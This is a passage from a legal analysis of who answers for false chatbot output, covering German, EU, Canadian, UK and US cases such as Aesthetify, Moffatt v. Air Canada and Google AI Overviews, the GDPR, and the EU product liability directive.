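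An association of doctors went to the regional court in Frankfurt over a Google AI Overview about a cosmetic operation. The association argued under competition law that Google was abusing its dominant position by giving users wrong medical information and drawing them away from the doctors' websites. The court rejected the application because it did not consider the Overview false when read as a whole, but it accepted that false information in an AI Overview could in principle be an abuse of a dominant position.

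The doctors in the Frankfurt case lost because they failed to show a falsehood, which Campact and the publishers did show, so the decision does not really conflict with the other two. It also shows that competition law can reach an AI summary that defames nobody because it names nobody. Competition law would not help a person who follows a chatbot's bad advice about household cleaners, since it protects rivals and customers in a market and the chatbot company gains no obvious advantage from the error.

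### Why an order to stop does not require fault

The Munich court could issue its injunction without finding that Google had been negligent. Section 1004 of the German Civil Code lets owners demand that others stop interfering with their property, and German courts apply the same principle to a person's or a company's reputation. The court, LG München I, states that fault is irrelevant to such a claim. Claims for damages fall under section 823, which requires intent or negligence.

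The difference makes sense because an order to stop repeating a false accusation takes away no right that Google had, whereas damages make a company pay for something that has already happened. The law usually requires a reason for moving that loss from the victim to the company. Similarly, if a neighbour builds a fence on your land after an honest surveying mistake, he has to move it, but it is less clear that he should pay you for a mistake he could not have avoided.

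Fault can become relevant again if the company disobeys a court order. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation of the Munich order, but German courts can impose it only if the company was to blame for the repetition. Blame could be difficult to judge with a language model. Google told the court that the disputed texts no longer appeared, and the judges replied that its algorithms might produce them again. If a similar accusation returns in different words, the dispute will be about whether Google did enough to prevent it.

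An injunction is much harder to get in the United States. American courts traditionally refused to forbid defamatory statements because an order against future speech resembles censorship. Some now allow a narrow order, but normally only after a trial has found the statement false. The Munich publishers got their order about four months after the first search, but it brought them no compensation. If they had lost customers, as Wolf River did, they could have recovered the money only by showing that Google was careless.

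### The duty to keep personal data accurate

A private person in Europe may be able to rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, instead of suing for defamation. The GDPR requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date". Companies must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay, and people can demand a correction. Personal data means any information relating to an identifiable person, true or false, so a chatbot that describes the councillor as a convicted fraudster is producing inaccurate personal data about him, even if nobody intended it and only one user saw it.

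The best-known test of this principle began when Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who is not a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third, and was serving 21 years in prison. None of this was true, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, which would have made it more believable to people who knew him. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority. Norway is not in the EU but applies the GDPR.

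In the complaint, noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output, adjust its model and pay a fine. By then OpenAI had added web search to ChatGPT, and the chatbot no longer gave the false answer, but noyb said the false information might still be inside the model. More than a year and a half later, no regulator appears to have published a decision.

OpenAI has two plausible defences. It could argue that a model contains only numbers and no record about Holmen that anyone could correct. Hamburg's data protection authority argued similarly in 2024 that language models do not store personal data. But this defence would not be enough, because the answer on the user's screen is still about Holmen. OpenAI could also argue that it warns users about errors. A task force of European data protection authorities concluded in May 2024 that such warnings are useful but do not satisfy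 the accuracy principle. It reasoned, much as the Munich court did, that warning readers to be careful leaves the false statement about the person unchanged.

Under the GDPR, a regulator can order a company to correct its data whatever the company knew or intended, much as a German court can issue an injunction. But in December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a fine requires an intentional or negligent breach. Someone who claims compensation is in a better position than Walters was, because the company has to prove that it was not responsible for the harm, and the claimant doesn't have to prove that it was careless. The claimant still has to show a breach of the GDPR and the damage it caused.

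Companies cannot use these rules because the GDPR protects only individual people. Google made this argument against the Munich publishers and LG München I agreed, so the publishers had to rely on German law's protection of business reputation. A European firm in Wolf River's position could not demand a correction under the GDPR, but its owner could if the chatbot accused him by name of cheating customers.

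## Should the business that deploys a chatbot answer for it?

If an airline's chatbot promises a passenger a refund that the airline does not offer, he has to rely on consumer law or the law on careless statements, because the promise defames nobody and contains no false information about him to correct. Consumer law suits unintended falsehoods well because it has long treated a trader's honest mistake much like a lie. It also applies mainly to the business that deploys the chatbot, even if another company built it.

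### Misleading customers without meaning to

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans misleading commercial practices, whether or not the trader intends to mislead. A trader's statement is misleading if it contains false information about, for example, the price, the product's main features or the customer's rights, and is likely to change the average consumer's decision about the purchase.

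Even proper care may not protect the trader. An Austrian agency, Team4 Travel, sold skiing holidays to British school groups and advertised exclusive access to rooms at certain hotels. Its contracts with the hotels guaranteed this exclusivity and set penalties for breach, but a rival booked rooms there anyway. According to Pinsent Masons' *Commercial practice can be unfair where trader acts with professional diligence*, the EU Court of Justice ruled in 2013 that if a brochure is misleading, a court need not ask whether the agency was careful.

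Two years later the same court dealt with a mistake much like a chatbot's. A Hungarian cable company told a customer, Mr Szabó, that his last bill covered the period up to 10 February 2011, when it ended on 10 January. He timed his cancellation by the wrong date and had to pay an extra 5,243 forints, about €20. The company argued that it had made a one-digit clerical error affecting one customer, who could have found the right date elsewhere. In *UPC Magyarorszag* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that one customer is enough and that it did not matter whether he could have checked the date. It called the alleged lack of intent "entirely irrelevant", although a country may consider intent when it sets the penalty.

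The directive covers only statements connected with selling or supplying a product, and the falsehood must concern something such as the product's features or the customer's rights. The airline's refund promise qualifies. A false statement by a shop's chatbot that customers could safely mix two cleaners it sells would also qualify, because the directive lists a product's risks and usage among its main characteristics. A wrong voting deadline does not qualify, even when it comes from a paid chatbot, because the date is not a feature of the service.

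Courts and authorities can order a trader to stop misleading consumers without proof that it acted intentionally or negligently. Since 2022, EU countries have had to give misled consumers access to compensation, but they can set conditions. Germany allows compensation only if the trader acted intentionally or negligently.

In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices. According to Fair's (2019) outline of the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) advertising law, an advertisement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers "acting reasonably under the circumstances" to their detriment. The FTC does not have to prove that the advertiser meant to deceive anyone. In the dispute that led to the D.C. Circuit's *Chrysler Corporation v. Federal Trade Commission* (1977), the agency's judge ruled against two car advertisements because they tended to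 make customers believe, wrongly, that a magazine had found all of Chrysler's small cars more economical than a rival's.

The FTC may treat AI errors more gently. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) reports that the agency proposed to distinguish deliberate ideological steering of a model from hallucinations. The agency reasons that hallucinations result from technical and resource limits and do not by themselves raise concerns under section 5. The FTC invited comments until 31 July 2026.

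This distinction fits section 5 badly because the legal test is how a statement affects consumers, not what caused it. A passenger who buys a ticket because of an invented refund is misled whether the cause is a technical limit or a dishonest manager. The proposal makes more sense as reassurance for model developers, who cannot promise that every answer on every subject will be true. It would not bind courts, but it could affect which cases the agency brings. That matters to the passenger because private people cannot sue under section 5, so he would need a state law or a negligence claim.

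### The clinic whose chatbot promoted its doctors

Aesthetify, a company in western Germany, offers beauty treatments such as Botox injections. Its managing directors are two doctors who appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". On 3 April 2025 someone asked the chatbot on its website whether Rick and Nick were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot answered yes and offered an appointment. In reply to two further questions it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and in "aesthetic treatments". Neither man had completed specialist training, and the last two titles do not exist in Germany.

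A consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, sent the company a warning a week later. Aesthetify switched the chatbot off at once. It then had the chatbot instructed to answer neutrally when a question contained the word *Facharzt* (medical specialist), and added a filter that suppressed the word in answers. The company admitted a "regrettable technical oversight" but refused to sign a penalty-backed promise not to repeat the claims. The association sued, and on 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled for it on every point (case 4 UKl 3/25).

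#### Whose statement was it?

Aesthetify's main defence was that the false answers were not its own. It argued that the chatbot worked autonomously from statistical probabilities, so no human had decided on any particular answer. The company also said that the IT firm that built the chatbot had trained it only on the clinic's website texts and FAQs, none of which called the directors specialists. But the website had at some point advertised the specialist titles of other doctors at the clinic. The model may have transferred a colleague's title to the directors, which would be a faithfulness error even though the source sentences were all accurate.

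The court was willing to assume that nobody at Aesthetify controlled the individual answers, but it still attributed them to the company because people had chosen to put a chatbot on the website and decided how to configure it. The judges relied on a 2021 decision by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, about software that generated contracts from customers' entries. They acknowledged that this software assembled passages written by people, which the chatbot perhaps did not, but they saw no legal difference because both programs handled each request without human involvement. Aesthetify could also limit what its chatbot said, as it showed when it repaired the chatbot.

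When someone else uses a business's facilities to break the law, as a seller on an online marketplace might, German competition law only requires the business to take reasonable precautions. Aesthetify tried to rely on this, but the court held that a chatbot is not a third party, so the company had committed the breach itself. Eckert (2026) concludes in *Liability for AI* that, at least under unfair competition law, whoever puts a chatbot on a website bears the risk of hallucination, even if the training data were accurate.

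#### Could the clinic have seen it coming?

The court added that Aesthetify would have lost even under the more lenient rule. People considering a cosmetic procedure want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, partly because botched treatments get so much publicity. The clinic knew this, since it advertised its other doctors' titles. Health care also demands stricter standards than most businesses. A careful clinic would therefore have expected the question and realised that the chatbot might hallucinate the answer. The judges reasoned that the company could have fixed the problem before launch, since it did so easily after the complaint.

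The argument from the easy fix relies on hindsight. The repair was simple because the association had told the company which claim was false. Before launch, it would have had to pick out the question that led to that claim from everything a patient might ask about prices, side effects or aftercare. Härting, a German law firm, observes that nobody setting up an AI assistant can realistically foresee every answer. The Hamm judges used the repair as evidence of both negligence and control. American federal courts may admit a later repair to prove that a company had control, but not to prove negligence, because that could discourage companies from making repairs.

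They still seem right about this clinic, because a doctor's qualifications are among the first things a patient asks about. The same reasoning would be harsh if the error concerned an obscure detail. The filter may also have made the chatbot less useful, because if it cannot print *Facharzt*, it will struggle to tell patients which of the clinic's doctors are specialists.

#### Do customers believe chatbots?

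Aesthetify argued that people know AI makes mistakes and would look at the doctors' accurate profiles on the website. The court saw no basis for this. It thought that many consumers particularly trust computer-generated answers because they consider machines less prone to error than humans. It added that Aesthetify would hardly have installed a chatbot it expected customers to distrust. The judges cited no research for their view of consumers, and people may become warier as they get used to chatbots. But under *UPC*, it was already irrelevant whether a customer could have checked the information.

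The court did not decide whether a business also answers for a false statement that a user provokes with a slanted question, because it considered these questions neutral. Slanted questions will be hard to tell from neutral ones. "Are Rick and Nick specialists?" suggests an answer, yet an ordinary patient would ask it that way. It would be fair to excuse a business when a user is trying to get a false answer, for example a competitor collecting evidence. But an innocent customer who happens to ask a leading question deserves the same protection as anyone else.

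Aesthetify had to stop making the three claims and pay €260 for the warning letter. It could be fined up to €250,000 for any repetition for which it was to blame. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the questions about attribution were important. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the judgment as not final in June 2026.

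### Air Canada and the bereavement fare

The Hamm order protects future customers but compensates nobody. A Canadian customer did get his money back, on a claim that required the company to be at fault. In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It told him he could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The answer linked to a page on the same website stating that the reduction did not apply after travel. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights and applied in time, but did not get the reduction.

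In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

1. *A duty of care.* Air Canada owed one to Moffatt because he was its customer.
2. *An untrue or misleading statement.* An Air Canada representative had already admitted that the chatbot used "misleading words".
3. *Carelessness.* The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
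4. *Reasonable reliance.* Moffatt had no reason to think that one part of the website was less reliable than another.
5. *Loss.* He would not have flown at short notice if he had known that he would have to pay the full fare.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

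Carelessness was easy to establish in *Moffatt*. Air Canada did not say what kind of chatbot it used, and the tribunal found the airline careless mainly because it could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a possible trend in *Moffatt* and the Hamm judgment towards making companies, in effect, strictly liable for chatbots on their own websites. But an airline that could document how it had tested its chatbot on refund rules might still win a case like Moffatt's, whereas good records would not have prevented the order in Hamm.

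*Moffatt* is also a weak precedent for hallucinations. The conversation took place less than three weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so the chatbot may have been an older program that followed a script. If so, somebody wrote the wrong answer, and it is easier to call that person careless. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. In a message to fellow law academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a superficial analysis of the problem.

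### Blaming the software in Utah and Britain

Utah law rules out one version of Air Canada's argument. Under the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a business accused of breaking a statute that the state's consumer protection division enforces cannot defend itself by showing that generative AI "made the violative statement". Utah first adopted such a rule in 2024.

Like California's AB 316, Utah's rule stops a business from blaming its AI but doesn't change what the state has to prove. Utah's main consumer statute covers a number of deceptive acts only if the business commits them knowingly or intentionally. An airline accused of such an act over a false refund promise could not blame its chatbot, but it might still argue that none of its staff knew about the promise. Utah also protects a business from fines for failing to disclose its use of AI if the chatbot clearly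 identifies itself as AI throughout the conversation, but this protection doesn't cover what the chatbot says about refunds.

Britain's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), takes a similar position. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says businesses are responsible for an AI agent just as they are for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes that the CMA's guidance is not itself legally binding.

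### Lawyers who file invented cases

Professionals who pass on a chatbot's output have had even less success in blaming the software. Lawyers in many countries have filed documents that cite court decisions a model made up. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of rulings about such citations. By November 2025 it had more than 500 entries, and he was adding several a day. It includes only cases in which a court noticed the made-up material. Many of the filings came from people without a lawyer.

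Courts rarely need to find that a lawyer who cited an invented case meant to mislead them. In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that it rests on a reasonable inquiry. A federal appeals court held in *Park v. Kim* (2024) that this inquiry requires lawyers at least to read the cases they cite, which would reveal any that do not exist.

A ruling by London's High Court in June 2025 shows how a person's state of mind affects the sanction. In a claim for about £89 million against a Qatari bank, a solicitor had filed 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that did not exist. His client had done the research with AI tools, and the solicitor had not checked it. Because he had not known that the cases were false, the court did not begin contempt proceedings, but it referred him to his regulator for failing to verify them.

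This duty is easy to justify because the lawyer reads the text before anyone relies on it and can look up a citation in a minute. A clinic's chatbot answers patients directly, at any hour, so nobody can approve each sentence first. The clinic can only check the system in advance and review its answers afterwards. The lawyers' cases therefore strongly support holding a deployer responsible when an employee copies an AI answer into a letter or price list, but they give less support when the chatbot answers customers by itself.

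### The case for making deployers pay

Deployers choose what a chatbot is for. Aesthetify could have limited its chatbot to booking appointments, but it let the chatbot answer questions about the doctors because that might attract patients. When a business saves wages or gains customers by automating its answers, there is a good case that it should also bear the cost of the wrong ones, because otherwise that cost falls on its customers.

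The deployer also usually knows the truth. Aesthetify knew its directors' qualifications and Air Canada knew its refund rules, while the company that trained the model may have known neither. Bhardwaj (2026) argues in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* that the companies that make chatbots should be accountable for the harm they cause. But the maker is often less able than a clinic to notice a mistake about that clinic's doctors.

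In *You can't blame the AI*, Heaton (2026) reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that a company would answer for inaccuracies in its summaries if it hired people to write them. They argue that an AI agent should likewise count as the agent of whoever deploys it.

But the comparison with an employee does not settle how strict the liability should be. An employer is liable for an employee's wrong, and an honest mistake is often a wrong only if the employee was careless. A chatbot cannot be careless, so a court needs another test. It could ask whether a human clerk who gave the same answer would have been careless, and a clerk who invented a refund policy almost certainly would be. This test is stricter than asking whether the airline took care in setting up the chatbot, because even a well-tested model occasionally makes up answers that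 no competent clerk would give. The airline would still not be liable if a competent clerk could have made the same mistake, for instance because an airport had published the wrong baggage rules.

The arguments for deployer liability weaken when an answer has nothing to do with the deployer's business. If a passenger asks an airline's chatbot when voter registration closes, the airline has no special knowledge of the subject and earns nothing from the answer. It still bears some blame, because it could have stopped the chatbot from discussing elections. But the model's provider knows much more about how the model handles such questions.

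### What a small firm cannot control

A dentist who rents a chatbot for $50 a month cannot inspect the model, and even if she could, she could not tell from its billions of numbers whether it will misstate a price. The provider may also replace the model with a newer version that fails on questions the old one answered correctly. Under the Hamm approach, the dentist is responsible for the chatbot's answers as if she had written them.

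Her contract may then prevent her from passing the loss on to the provider. Providers' standard terms often disclaim accuracy and limit damages to what the customer paid over the previous twelve months. The dentist could recover at most $600 under such a limit, even if a false promise to hundreds of patients cost her $20,000. Several large AI companies promise to protect business customers against copyright claims over a model's output, but these promises do not normally cover false statements.

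Law firms advise deployers to negotiate contractual protections. Cripps' *Agentic AI and consumers* recommends these, along with thorough testing, when a business buys an AI system. An airline can demand such protections, but a dentist usually has to accept the standard terms or find another supplier, whose terms are likely to be similar. English and German courts can strike down some unreasonable standard terms between businesses, but a small firm may lose this protection if American law governs its contract.

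### Sharing the loss with the provider

Customers should not have to work out which company in a supply chain caused an error, so it makes sense to let them claim from the business they dealt with. That business should then be able to recover the money from the model's provider if the fault lay in the model. This right of recourse also affects safety. Suppose 10,000 small businesses use the same model, and a flaw costs each of them $100 a year in refunds. Together they lose $1 million a year, and the provider could remove the flaw for $200,000. If the contracts rule out recourse, the provider bears none of the loss, and no single business will sue or change supplier over $100. If the provider has to reimburse the businesses, it saves money by fixing the model.

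Conversely, if only the provider were liable, the dentist would have little reason to spend ten minutes giving the chatbot her current price list, even though she could do it more easily than anyone else. Recourse should therefore depend on who could have prevented the particular error. The provider should probably bear most of the loss if the chatbot invents a discount despite having the right list, but the loss should stay with the dentist if she uploaded last year's list.

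Recourse is no help to the customer if the dentist goes bankrupt before paying him. Joint liability solves this by letting the customer claim the whole amount from either company, leaving them to divide it afterwards. Unlimited joint liability, however, would make the provider an insurer for thousands of businesses it does not supervise, and it might respond by raising prices or turning small firms away. A reasonable compromise is to make the provider jointly liable only when its own shortcomings contributed to the false answer. The customer will seldom have evidence of this, so both companies would need to keep records of the model version, its instructions and the conversation.

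Insurance could spread the loss, but some insurers are withdrawing from this risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Under the broadest, a business's general liability policy does not cover injury, property damage or defamation claims that arise from generative AI. Such a policy would not normally cover the airline's false statement about a refund, because the loss was purely financial. Professional liability insurance is more likely to cover it, but W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, has drafted an exclusion for those policies that applies to almost any use of AI. Insurers are cautious partly because a single faulty model could lead to claims from thousands of policyholders at once.

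Businesses can buy specialist insurance for AI failures, but it may not cover ordinary hallucinations. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering policies, developed by the start-up Armilla, for losses caused by underperforming AI tools, including chatbots. The policies pay only if the system performs worse than it did when Armilla first assessed it. If a clinic's chatbot got 5 percent of its answers wrong at the assessment and still does, the clinic would pay for those mistakes itself.

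## Can a false answer count as a defective product?

Someone injured by a chatbot's advice may prefer to sue the company that built the model, especially if the business that deployed it has no money or insurance. Product liability law offers a way to do so, because it makes manufacturers compensate people hurt by defective products. The victim does not need a contract with the manufacturer and usually does not have to prove carelessness. Product-safety regulation, by contrast, sets rules that companies must follow before and while they sell a product, and an authority can enforce them before anyone gets hurt.

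Of the four test cases, the false safety advice fits product liability best, because that law developed around physical injuries. But a chatbot causes injuries through words, and courts have been reluctant to call words a product.

### Horseradish, mushrooms and flight charts

On 31 December 2016 an Austrian newspaper recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and had a toxic skin reaction. In *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A court has to judge a product by its own characteristics, and the bad advice concerned horseradish, not the newspaper. The advice was a service, and the newspaper was only its medium. The reader could still bring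 a claim based on fault under national law.

The commentary *Product Liability for Information products?* accepts this result but not all of the court's arguments. One difficulty is that people buy a newspaper for what is printed in it, so it is odd to treat the articles as separate from the product.

American courts make a similar distinction. In 1988, mushroom enthusiasts who relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued Putnam, the American publisher, which had neither written nor edited the book. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the ideas in a book are not a product, though its paper and print may be. The judges feared that liability without fault would deter people from sharing ideas. They refused to make an exception for practical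 guides because they saw no clear line between a book on how to exercise and one on how to live a good life. They also held that Putnam had no duty to check the book's accuracy.

The enthusiasts' better argument relied on a series of cases about aeronautical charts, which American courts do treat as products. A 1981 case concerned a chart for landing at Las Vegas. Its words and figures were all correct, but two of its drawings appeared to have the same scale when one covered 15 miles and the other three. In 1985 a California court considered a chart that left out the highest ground near an airport. In another case that year, a chart publisher was liable even though it had accurately copied a faulty landing procedure from the US government.

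The judges in *Winter* called a chart a highly technical tool, like a compass, and compared the mushroom encyclopedia to a book on how to use a compass. They added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be in the same category as the compass. This distinction is weaker than it sounds, because a forager who compares a mushroom with a picture and reads the word "edible" is using the book much as a pilot uses a chart.

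### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law that did not mention software. According to a European Parliament summary, the new directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for member states to write the rules into national law. If a country misses that deadline, someone injured there cannot rely on the directive against a private company, although national judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

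Chatbots released before that date stay under the old rules unless a substantial modification, which can be made through a software update, turns them into new products. Replacing the underlying model could qualify if it changes the system's purpose or performance in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee and also increases the danger.

#### Software is a product, but information is not

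The directive expressly includes software in its definition of a product, whether it runs on the user's device or on a company's servers. Recital 13 names AI systems and treats their providers as manufacturers. A free chatbot is also covered if a company offers it commercially. Open-source software developed and supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is responsible for the result.

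Under the same recital, information is not a product, so the rules do not cover the contents of an e-book or a media file. A chatbot company will argue that its answers are information. But recitals are not binding, and this one does not address software whose main function is to generate information.

#### What counts as a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The relevant expectations are those of the public at large, not those of the injured person. A court considers how the company presents the product, how people can be expected to use it, and whether the product can learn after release. A manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

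Warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe. A notice that AI can make mistakes may affect what the public expects, but a company cannot escape liability simply by listing everything that might go wrong. However, a better competing product or a later improvement does not by itself prove that a product was defective.

#### Which losses count

The directive covers only death or personal injury, damage to property, and loss of data. It excludes property that the victim uses only for work, and data that the victim uses for work even in part. Only individuals can claim. Under Recital 24, purely financial losses and privacy violations do not create liability on their own.

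These limits exclude the airline passenger, who lost only money, and the voter, who lost only her chance to vote. Wolf River, the solar company that says a false AI summary drove customers away, could not claim either. The councillor cannot recover for damage to his reputation, but he might try to claim if the invented conviction left him with an illness such as depression, because personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. He would have to show that the software was unsafe and that its answer caused the illness, and courts may hesitate to let people bring defamation claims as product liability claims. Of the four test cases, only the woman whose lungs were injured by a mixture of cleaners has an obvious claim.

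#### Help with proof

The claimant has to prove a defect, her injury and the link between them. That would be hard for someone without access to the model, so the directive lets her ask the court to order relevant evidence from the company once she has shown that her claim is plausible. It also requires courts to presume some of what she has to prove:

- *The company withholds evidence.* If it disobeys an order to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective.
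- *The product breaks a safety rule.* The court presumes a defect if the rule was mandatory and meant to prevent this kind of injury.
- *The product obviously malfunctions.* The directive's example is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use.
- *The injury is typical of the defect.* Once she has established the defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury.
- *The case is too complex to prove.* If she faces excessive difficulty despite the company's disclosures, she needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI system works.

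The company can rebut each presumption. It can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time, although countries may remove this defence for particular types of product. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the company's own staff knew. Researchers have documented hallucinations for years, so a company can hardly claim that nobody could have discovered them.

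Manufacturers can usually defend themselves by showing that a defect arose after they sold the product. This defence fails if the defect comes from software or an update that the manufacturer still controls, and chatbot companies generally control theirs. Terms of use cannot exclude or limit liability to the injured person, so a clause telling users to check every answer would not protect the company.

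### Is a chatbot more like a book or a compass?

The case for treating a chatbot's answer as information is simple. The directive does not apply when a publisher prints the sentence "this mushroom is edible", and the sentence is no different on a screen. *Krone* also suggests that advice about another physical object does not concern the product that delivers the advice. It might seem arbitrary to make a company strictly liable for a sentence only because software wrote it.

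In *Krone*, however, a columnist wrote the advice, and the newspaper would have carried a correct version equally well. A chatbot's answer results from running the software, which is how recital 13 describes software causing damage. To prevent similar errors, the company may have to change the model, its training or the checks on its output. The ability to produce answers is therefore a characteristic of the software, unlike the columnist's advice, which was separate from the printed newspaper.

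The directive already covers some products that harm people by giving them bad information. Under the directive, live traffic data in a navigation system and a service that monitors someone's health through sensors both count as components. These examples concern digital services linked to other products, so they do not settle whether the directive covers a standalone chatbot, but they make it harder to argue that a product stops being one when it gives someone information.

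The better reading is probably that an answer the model generates comes from a product, while a passage it merely reproduces from an e-book remains information. The claimant's case is stronger when the answer is based on a photograph, because an assistant that classifies a mushroom from a picture works like a measuring instrument. No court appears to have applied the new directive to a chatbot yet, and some courts may consider recital 13 decisive.

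### A poisonous mushroom

Suppose a company launches an AI assistant in Austria in March 2027 and advertises that it can identify plants and fungi from photographs. In October, a hiker photographs a pale death cap, a deadly mushroom that can resemble an edible field mushroom. She asks whether she can eat it, and the assistant calls it a field mushroom and says yes. She cooks it for herself and her husband. Both become seriously ill, and she needs a liver transplant. Assume Austria has put the directive into national law by then.

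The hiker must first persuade the court that the assistant is software and that her claim is not about mere information. The company would cite *Krone* and argue that only the mushroom was dangerous. She would reply that the company sold a tool for identifying mushrooms, and that it identified a deadly one as edible.

The hiker then has to show a defect. The advertisement matters because it invited people to use the assistant this way, and many people who photograph a wild mushroom want to know whether it is edible. The public might accept that an assistant cannot identify every mushroom, but it is entitled to expect that the assistant will not label a death cap safe to eat. The hiker could argue that this was an obvious malfunction. If the court disagreed, she could request the company's tests on poisonous species and its records of similar complaints.

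To prove causation, she has to show that the mushroom poisoned her and that she ate it because of the answer. The hospital's tests and remains of the meal can establish the first. A saved conversation from just before dinner is good evidence of the second, and so is her husband's testimony that they had planned to throw the mushroom away if the assistant was unsure. Her claim would be much weaker if an experienced friend had already told her it was safe. The directive's presumption about typical injuries helps her, because poisoning is the injury you would expect when a tool labels poisonous mushrooms edible.

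Suppose the court values her lost earnings at €30,000, her other expenses at €10,000 and her pain and suffering at €80,000. If the assistant had displayed a clear warning never to eat a mushroom based on a photograph, the court might find her one-quarter responsible and reduce the total from €120,000 to €90,000. If her health insurer paid for the transplant, it may be able to recover that cost from the company.

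Her husband can claim even though he never used the assistant. His wife's carelessness would not normally reduce his compensation, since the directive does not let a company pay less just because a third person contributed to the harm. The court could still reduce it if he had seen the warning himself.

If the assistant was an app built on another company's model, the couple could sue the app's maker, and also the model's developer if the model was a defective component. Whoever paid the couple could then seek a contribution from the other under national law.

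### Can an error rate be a defect?

Every language model makes some mistakes, so a court has to decide whether the relevant defect is the single wrong answer or the model's tendency to give such answers. An exploding bottle is defective even if the factory has an excellent safety record, because that bottle differs from the ones the factory meant to make. If a court treats a false answer like that bottle, the company pays for every injury such an answer causes. But all users may be using the same model, and the same process produces both right and wrong answers. On this view, no individual item is faulty, so the claimant has to argue that the model's design is defective.

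EU law already accepts that a risk of failure can amount to a defect. In 2015 the Court of Justice held that a pacemaker or implantable defibrillator from a series with an abnormally high risk of failure could be defective, even if nobody had shown that a particular patient's device was faulty. The new directive adopts this principle for products from the same production series and refers to the very high safety expectations for life-sustaining devices.

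A court can compare one pacemaker with others that do the same job, but a general chatbot has no agreed normal error rate, and it would be hard to establish one for every question people might ask. Dai, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, report that a court in Hangzhou relied partly on the lack of testable quality standards when it held that generative AI is not a product. That objection is less convincing for an assistant that identifies mushrooms, because anyone can test it on photographs of known species.

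The choice of error rate also matters. Suppose people submit 100,000 photographs, of which 1,000 show deadly mushrooms. An assistant that called every mushroom safe would be right about 99 percent of the photographs and wrong about every deadly one. The number of dangerous errors is

$$N \times d \times m,$$

where $N$ is the number of photographs, $d$ the share that show deadly species, and $m$ the probability that the assistant calls a deadly mushroom safe. If $m$ is 2 percent, 20 people receive dangerous advice, even if the assistant's overall accuracy looks excellent. If $m$ is zero but the assistant wrongly rejects many edible mushrooms, people lose some meals and nobody is poisoned.

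A low error rate should therefore not protect the company if it could easily have prevented the remaining errors. The assistant could name possible species but refuse to call any wild mushroom safe from a photograph alone. Users would lose very little, since a careful expert would give the same advice. An error that persists despite good design and extensive testing is harder to call a defect, particularly if the company never promoted the assistant for that subject.

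This approach brings product liability closer to negligence, because a court has to consider what design would have been reasonable. The two still differ in that a company cannot defeat a product liability claim merely by showing that its engineers tried hard or followed industry practice if the public was entitled to a safer product.

### American courts after *Garcia*

The leading American ruling on chatbots as products concerned an app's design, not a factual error. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to the company's chatbot characters, died by suicide. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims proceed, including product liability. She treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design, not the ideas or expressions in it. The alleged design flaws included failing to verify users' ages, offering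 no way to report problems, and making characters imitate human mannerisms. The judge also let Garcia pursue claims against Google as the alleged maker of a component.

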